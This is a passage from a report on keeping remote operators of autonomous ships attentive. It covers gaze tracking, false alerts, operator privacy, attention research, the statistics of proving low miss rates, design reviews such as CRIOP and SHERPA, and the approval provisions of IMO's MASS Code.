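Gaze tracking is more useful when there has been no alert. If the operator has not looked at Marit within the time the ship can safely go unchecked, the system could gently highlight its panel. It is safer to infer that an operator who has not looked at a ship is unaware of its state than to infer that one who has looked is aware of it. Monitoring attention is easier in cars, because a driver should nearly always be watching the road, whereas an operator with three ships has good reasons to look away from any one of them.

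Moving information is riskier. In 2011, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues studied people who were so absorbed in steering a ground robot that they did not understand that its low battery had made it start returning to base. Briefly replacing the display they were fixated on with an explanation helped people recognise the problem. In a ROC, the same measure could hide a camera picture just as the operator was steering by it. A message beside the picture is safer, although the operator may overlook it.

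A colleague called to help may also be distracted. When a watchkeeper fell asleep on the cargo ship BBC Marmara, an operator ashore monitoring vessel traffic could have intervened but was busy with another task. *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara*, the summary of the official investigation, attributes this to a lack of training and procedures for dealing with distraction. A call for help should therefore require an answer, and go to a third person if the colleague doesn't respond.

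No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often an attention-aware system detects an inattentive operator in a ROC, or how often it disturbs an attentive one. A company that installs one now has to find out for itself, for example by staging silent faults in a simulator and comparing operators with and without the system.

### Objections from the people being watched

False alerts are the most immediate problem. A system that checks once a minute and wrongly flags 5% of attentive minutes would interrupt an attentive operator three times an hour, and she would soon learn to dismiss it. Waiting for several flagged minutes in a row would remove many of these errors, but it would delay the response to real lapses in attention. It would also remove few errors with a lasting cause, such as a new pair of glasses. A silent highlight disturbs the operator much less than a sound, so more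 false alerts are acceptable with a highlight.

Operators may also object to having a camera on their face for twelve hours. The recordings could reveal illness or a bad night's sleep, and a manager could use them to decide whose contract to renew. Some operators would then hide their tiredness when they ought to ask for relief. The usual reply is that the equipment protects operators as well as ships. That is more convincing if the software analyses the video at the desk, deletes it at once, and reports only what somebody needs to act on, such as "no response at desk 2". But without recordings, nobody can later check whether the system was right.

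The law does not rule out such systems. The EU's AI Act restricts software that infers workers' emotions, but its recitals treat fatigue as a physical state and exclude, for example, systems that detect tired pilots and drivers from the restriction. Data protection rules still apply, and a company would find it harder to justify recording heartbeats than timing unanswered alerts.

Operators can also defeat the measure, as crews did by covering their sensors. If managers reward looking at every ship once a minute, operators will sweep their eyes across the screens that often, whether or not they take anything in. They are less likely to defeat a check that rarely bothers them and doesn't affect their pay. Switching the check off should alert a supervisor and leave a record. On NCL Salten, that might have drawn attention to the silent watch alarm before the ship reached the fjord.

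### Testing a design or policing a shift

A measure can be good enough to compare two displays but too unreliable to judge one operator at one moment. Suppose the average gaze scores of attentive and inattentive operators differ by one standard deviation. With the cutoff halfway between the two averages, a single reading classifies an operator correctly only 69% of the time. Averaging 16 independent readings raises this to about 98%, because it makes the random error four times smaller.

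Researchers testing a design can collect those readings from many people over many trials. They can also stop the simulation to ask questions, and participants face no consequences for doing badly. A system that enforces attention during a shift has to judge one person from the last few seconds or minutes. Extra readings help less here because readings taken a few seconds apart tend to share the same errors, and the ship may miss its turn before the system has collected enough of them.

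During live operation, a ROC should therefore check only for states that are fairly easy to recognise: an empty chair, eyes that stay closed, an alert without a response, or a ship that nobody has looked at for too long. It should use the simulator to test whether operators understand what they see, so that wrong answers can lead to better displays or more practice.

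## How far the evidence can support a safety claim

Before a flag state certifies a remote operations centre (ROC), the company has to convince it that the operators will notice problems and act in time. A testable claim would be that an operator supervising three ships responds in time to at least 999 of every 1,000 requests for help, whereas a promise that operators "will remain attentive" is too vague to test. Laboratory experiments, simulator trials and design reviews can support a claim like this, but they leave the response rate largely unproven.

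### From the laboratory to the control room

Most experiments on attention used short, artificial tasks. These tasks differ from work in a ROC in several ways, and the differences bias the results in opposite directions.

| Feature | Typical laboratory task | ROC | Laboratory results are probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours or less, often once | Full shifts, for months or years | Too optimistic |
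| Signals | Several an hour or more | Serious events perhaps months apart | Too optimistic |
| Events to check | Often one every second or two | Few, and mostly slow | Too pessimistic |
| Time to notice a signal | A second or so | Often minutes | Too pessimistic |
| Skill | Mostly students with little practice | Licensed seafarers | Somewhat too pessimistic |
| Stakes | Course credit or a small payment | Lives, ships and the operator's job | Uncertain |
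| Freedom to organise the work | Fixed seat, task and pace | Can move, talk, set timers and choose what to check | Too pessimistic |

Session length probably matters less than it seems, because most of the decline measured in the laboratory comes within the first half-hour. The experiments' main omission is the months in which an operator comes to expect that nothing will happen. Skill also helps less than one might expect. Seafarers should be better at interpreting radar echoes, but the senior anaesthesiologists described earlier scored no better than their juniors on the clinical questions. High stakes may encourage effort or make an operator reluctant to stop a ship on an uncertain warning sign.

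Studies of experts doing real work are a useful check on these guesses. Few exist for ROCs, but there are some for breast cancer screening, where radiologists look for rare signs of disease. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Rarity therefore affects detection even among experts whose mistakes could harm real patients. For the same reason, a simulator exercise with a fault every few minutes probably overstates how well ROC operators detect faults in real work.

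The effect of time on task transferred less well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with nearly 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres, where two readers check each batch of mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so the two would not reach the same images at the end of a batch. If detection fell during a batch, reversing the order should have caught more cancers. Detection rates were almost identical, at 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% without it. However, the readers set their own pace and had to decide on every case, whereas an operator passively monitoring vessels may have nothing to decide for an hour.

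A company therefore can't take a laboratory miss rate, adjust it for the differences in the table, and use the result in a safety claim. Nobody has measured most of the adjustments, and there is no reason to expect the optimistic and pessimistic errors to cancel out. Laboratory results are stronger evidence about which of two designs will work better, as long as the mechanism behind the difference also operates in a ROC.

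### Hancock's objection

The psychologist Peter Hancock would regard the readers' freedom to set their own pace as important. In *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), he argues that the vigilance decrement is partly "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Experimenters make people watch a display they did not choose, at a pace they cannot change, for signals that mean nothing to them. This imposed task helps cause the decline in performance, which is then mistaken for a basic limit of human attention.

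A ROC operator's task is also imposed, because the company chooses the ships, the screens and the hours. A decline in attention that depends on imposed conditions can therefore still occur in a ROC. The wartime radar observers whose lapses prompted Mackworth's research were doing real work and had strong reasons to succeed. Their lapses are evidence against meaningless signals being the whole explanation, but not against Hancock's point about imposed displays.

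People who organise their own monitoring also miss things. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance Impossible*, studied pilots doing a practical monitoring task in a simulator. The pilots failed to monitor partly because their minds wandered and partly because they were conscientiously doing other flying tasks. An operator with more freedom may therefore be less bored but more distracted by other work.

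Hancock's argument shifts responsibility from the operator to the designer, which is useful whether or not the decline is also a basic limit. The argument could be tested by having two groups of operators supervise the same simulated ships for several weeks, with one group following a fixed schedule of checks and the other deciding what to check and when. If Hancock is right, detection should decline less in the second group. Without such a test, a company shouldn't assume either that its operators will follow Mackworth's curve or that professional work protects them from it.

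### Does "lost attention" explain an error?

Suppose a ship hits a dinghy and an investigator concludes that the operator had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence is that she did not know about the dinghy, the conclusion only restates that fact in technical terms.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" are often everyday ideas with scientific labels. Researchers who use them substitute one broad term for another instead of breaking the problem into parts they can measure. The explanations are also hard to refute, because any error can count as a sign of lost awareness. In addition, people apply them to too many situations.

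How investigators explain an accident affects what changes afterwards. If they blame complacency, managers may tell operators to concentrate, but designers can act on a more specific finding, such as that the alert appeared silently in the corner of a screen while the operator was steering another ship.

Bernhard Hommel and colleagues went further in *No One Knows What Attention Is* (2019), arguing that "attention" has too many meanings to name a single mental or neural system, and that researchers use it both for the thing they want to explain and for its cause. For example, someone might say that an operator noticed a ferry because she attended to it, when the only evidence that she attended is that she noticed it. Hommel and colleagues proposed starting from the mechanisms that guide action. These have to favour some information over the rest, so selection is a by-product and needs no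 separate attention system. The philosopher Wayne Wu disagreed in *We Know What Attention Is!* (2024), arguing that experimenters already share a workable idea of attention as selecting something in order to guide behaviour.

In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, arguing that each has a large body of experimental evidence and can be measured separately from performance. The concepts also yield falsifiable predictions and point to different remedies. An operator with too much work needs fewer ships to supervise, while one with poor situation awareness may need a better display. An operator with poor awareness can also perform well until something unexpected happens, so good routine performance doesn't show good awareness.

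The dispute depends largely on whether anybody measured the operator's mental state independently of the error. Suppose researchers pause a simulation before a hazard appears and ask 40 operators which vessel is closest. Of the 30 who answer correctly, 3 (10%) then respond to the hazard too late, compared with 6 (60%) of the 10 who answer wrongly. In this example, awareness predicts late responses, and the result could have come out differently. Investigators of a real accident usually have no such earlier measurement, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is much stronger there.

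The terms are therefore useful for naming groups of problems and as measures in experiments, but they are poor for judging a particular operator. It helps to be more specific. "Lost attention" would cover both failures among Han's engineers: not taking in a reading and not recognising that it had changed. Trend lines, however, are a better remedy for the second failure than for the first.

IMO's MASS Code defines situational awareness but not "operational attentiveness", and provides no measure of either. To support a safety claim about them, a company has to choose something it can observe, such as whether the operator can name the ship's main hazard within 90 seconds of an alert.

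### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a company runs 32 independent simulator trials and the operators miss nothing. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because people with a modest miss rate will sometimes get through 32 trials without a miss. If p is the true miss rate, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

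p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 32 trials, p is 8.9%. Operators who miss about one failure in eleven would still complete all 32 trials without a miss once in every 20 attempts. For more than about 30 trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of p.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

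To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the operators miss one, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The trials also have to be independent. If four operators do eight trials each, one inattentive or unusually careful person affects a quarter of the results. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With an r of 0.3, the 32 trials provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the highest miss rate compatible with the results is about 25%.

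Realistic trials take a long time. Suppose operators work two-hour simulator sessions, and a serious failure occurs in only one session out of 20 so that they do not expect it. Each trial of a failure then takes 20 sessions, or 40 hours of operator time. Thirty-two trials take 1,280 hours, and 3,000 trials take 120,000 hours, or about 70 working years. Putting a failure in every session would cut these totals by 95%, but operators would then know to expect one.

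Measuring response times instead of counting misses gets more information from each trial, but a small number of trials still can't reliably show how often operators will respond too late. Suppose operators take 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and have to respond within 175 seconds. If the times follow a normal curve, 0.6% of responses will be late. If they follow a log-normal curve, which has a longer tail of slow responses, 2% will be late. Thirty-two trials can't reliably show which curve is right. Neither curve accounts for operators who never notice the problem, because they have no response time.

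An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many ship-years. A fleet that averages three accidents a year would still have none in about 5% of years, so one accident-free year doesn't rule out an average that high. Suppose conventional ships of the same type average one serious accident every 50 ship-years. Showing with 95% confidence that remotely supervised ships are no worse would take about 150 ship-years without a serious accident, or 50 years for a fleet of three.

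### What design reviews add

Since no affordable trial can establish a very low miss rate, companies also need methods for finding faults in the design. One is CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability study), which the Norwegian oil and gas industry developed in 1990 for control rooms. A CRIOP team prepares documents and scenarios, works through checklists of good practice, analyses critical scenarios with the people who will use the room, and plans how to correct the weak points.

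*Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) adapted the scenario analysis for milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry designed to cross a canal in Trondheim. The twelve participants in its two-hour online workshop included designers, engineers, mariners and people with control room experience, and four of them belonged to the team developing the system.

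The workshop covered one handover, in which a partly submerged log lies in the ferry's path and the ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator ashore. The organisers' diagram showed who does what, and in what order. At each event, the participants asked what could go wrong, what the operator would want to do, how she would learn of the problem, and how she might misunderstand it.

The workshop found faults at several levels:

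- The plan for operating the ferry assumed a safety operator on board and did not set out the duties of an operator ashore. It had no list of situations that required intervention.
- There were no agreed principles for alarms. Participants considered screen messages insufficient by themselves, and wanted them in the centre of the main screen instead of the lower left corner.
- The camera picture did not mark the object that the ferry had detected, so an operator could mistake another object for the hazard.
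- The ferry could drop anchor and wait, but nobody had planned how to collect the passengers or resume the crossing.
- Operators had no procedure for reporting incidents or near-accidents, and it was unclear how they would deal with maintenance.

According to Hoem and colleagues, an earlier hazard analysis of the ferry had not identified these weak points, so the two hours were worthwhile. The result also shows that the findings of a hazard analysis depend heavily on where analysts draw the boundary of the system. Hoem and colleagues describe another analysis, of two urban ferries, that left out the shore control centre except to mention it as a possible safeguard.

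The workshop could not show how often operators would make these errors. None of the participants was a remote operator, because the job did not yet exist. They saw screenshots instead of using the simulator, and considered a single operator with no other ferries to watch. They also had time to think, and Hoem and colleagues point out that what people say they would do may differ from what they do. All the participants said afterward that they considered the results valid, but this is weak evidence because they were judging their own conclusions. A full CRIOP study normally takes several days and covers several scenarios.

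The findings also came late, because the developers had designed the ferry before they considered the shore control room. Changes such as adding an automatic sprinkler system would therefore have been expensive. A company should run the first workshop while it can still change the ship, and repeat the workshop with trained operators once it has a working simulator.

Error prediction is more systematic than a workshop discussion. In SHERPA, a well-established method, analysts divide a job into small steps and identify the credible errors at each one, such as acting too late, checking the wrong object or passing on incomplete information. They then record the consequences of each error, whether the operator could still recover, and how a design change might help. The human factors researcher Kirsty Lynch has made error predictions for a ROC.

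Suppose one step is "open the display of the ship that raised the alert". A credible error is to open another ship's display, especially if the two look alike. The operator could recover if the ship's name and colour were always in view, so the analysis yields a design rule. It can also reveal errors that no participant happens to make in a short simulator trial. But analysts usually have to estimate how likely each error is, and a step-by-step list is a poor way to discover what operators will do after a year of quiet watches. For example, analysts may foresee that someone could skip a check but not that everyone will eventually stop doing it.

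Simulator trials with seeded failures show what people actually do. In one trial described earlier, operators did worse with three vessels than with one. A workshop might have suggested this problem but could not have measured the difference.

These trials test only the failures that somebody thought to include. An operator may be good at spotting a frozen camera picture and a drifting sensor, yet miss a tug and barge that the software has mistaken for separate vessels. The methods therefore work best in sequence. A workshop and an error prediction can provide a list of failures, and simulator trials can then show which ones operators miss. Later incidents in service should add failures that nobody had imagined. This sequence gives good reasons to improve a design, but it doesn't establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

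### What the MASS Code asks for

IMO's MASS Code sets no acceptable miss rate. Its basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the company and the flag state agree on the detailed criteria. The Code is not mandatory, so its provisions set out what companies and states "should" do.

The approval process has five steps, which can overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval, and operation. In the second step, the company submits a summary of how people and software share the tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should let the flag state evaluate the operators' expected workload and the support they get for thinking and deciding. It is therefore the natural place for evidence about alert rates, the number of ships per operator, and the time operators need to understand a situation.

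The risk assessment should cover the ROC as well as the ship. It should include random failures, failures caused by poor work processes, and failures that arise from the system's structure, such as unforeseen interactions between its parts. The company should remove hazards where it can, reduce the rest with safeguards that are mainly independent of each other, and then verify that the safeguards work.

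If the operator and the fallback state fail independently, a company can make a strong safety claim from modest evidence about each. Suppose a ship sends 100 requests for help a year, the operator responds too late 9% of the time, and the fallback state then fails 1% of the time. Both safeguards fail together 0.09 times a year, or about once in 11 years. Now suppose the fog that delays the operator also obstructs the sensors that the fallback state needs, so that it fails in 20% of the cases where the operator is late. Both then fail 1.8 times a year. A company that multiplies the two failure rates has to show that the same conditions don't cause both failures.

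Under the Code's provisions on the human element, IMO's term for the role of people in safety, designers should consider the operators' characteristics, competence, tasks and working environment throughout a system's life. Remote operators should also take an active part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios" before certification, which would fill the largest gap in the milliAmpere2 workshop. Simulation can provide part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale testing. The flag state can issue provisional certificates for that testing, limiting the period and area in which the ship may operate.

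A ROC should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The attached record lists the restrictions on the ROC, and the model form includes the human element and the number of control stations as possible headings. Surveyors should inspect and test the ROC before it receives the certificate, at regular intervals afterwards, and after major changes. The survey provisions do not specify a test of how well operators notice problems, so a flag state that wants one will have to ask for it.

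Under the Code, evidence from one ship may not apply to two, so if a flag state has approved operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind its approval. Each ship should have its own document setting the minimum staff. If a ROC operates several ships, every flag state that issued one of these documents should approve a shared plan for watchkeeping. The staffing decision should consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so a flag state has grounds to ask what happens when fog affects the whole fleet at once.

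### The experience-building phase

IMO plans an experience-building phase before it writes the binding Code, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). During this phase, it will collect and analyse data on how the voluntary version works in practice and identify what needs to change.

The Maritime Safety Committee produced a draft framework for the phase in May (Infomarine, *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, 2026). There is no outcome yet, as the committee will continue the work at its next session on 14–18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). IMO then plans to develop the mandatory Code in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032 (MarineLink, *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous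 Ships*, 2026).

The quality of the data will matter at least as much as the quantity. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, a commentary for the trade association Shipping Australia, warns that evidence from narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence. She wants reports to state where the ship was, how long it spent in each mode of operation, who had control, and whether conditions were normal. They should also include near misses, failed transfers of control, and operators' accounts of what was unclear or created workload. The time spent in each mode is especially important because five late responses are hard to interpret without knowing how many hours or requests for help they came from.

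Her list would need some additions to answer questions about attention:

- how many ships each operator was supervising, and how long she had been on watch
- every request for help, including those that went well, with the time of the alert, the operator's first command and the last moment at which a command would have worked
- every takeover, with what made the operator notice the problem
- every failure that raised no alert, with how and when somebody found it
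- the results of seeded failures in simulators, using the same scenarios in different ROCs

A realistic amount of data could show how often operators respond late to requests for help, but not that the ships are as safe as conventional ones. Suppose 20 ships report for a year and a half, or 30 ship-years in total. If none has a serious accident, the true rate could still be one accident per ten ship-years, which is far too high to support a claim of equal safety. But if each ship sails 300 days a year and asks for help once a day, the fleet will make 9,000 requests in that time. If operators respond too late to nine of them, the late-response rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.19%. The interval would be wider if a few operators accounted for most of the late responses.

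That would be far better evidence about handovers than any simulator trial. It would not cover failures that the automation did not detect, which people can find only by reviewing recordings or dealing with the consequences. The Code recommends that ships and ROCs keep their data for at least 30 days. If someone discovers a software fault after two months, the company may already have deleted the recordings that would show how many times operators had missed it.
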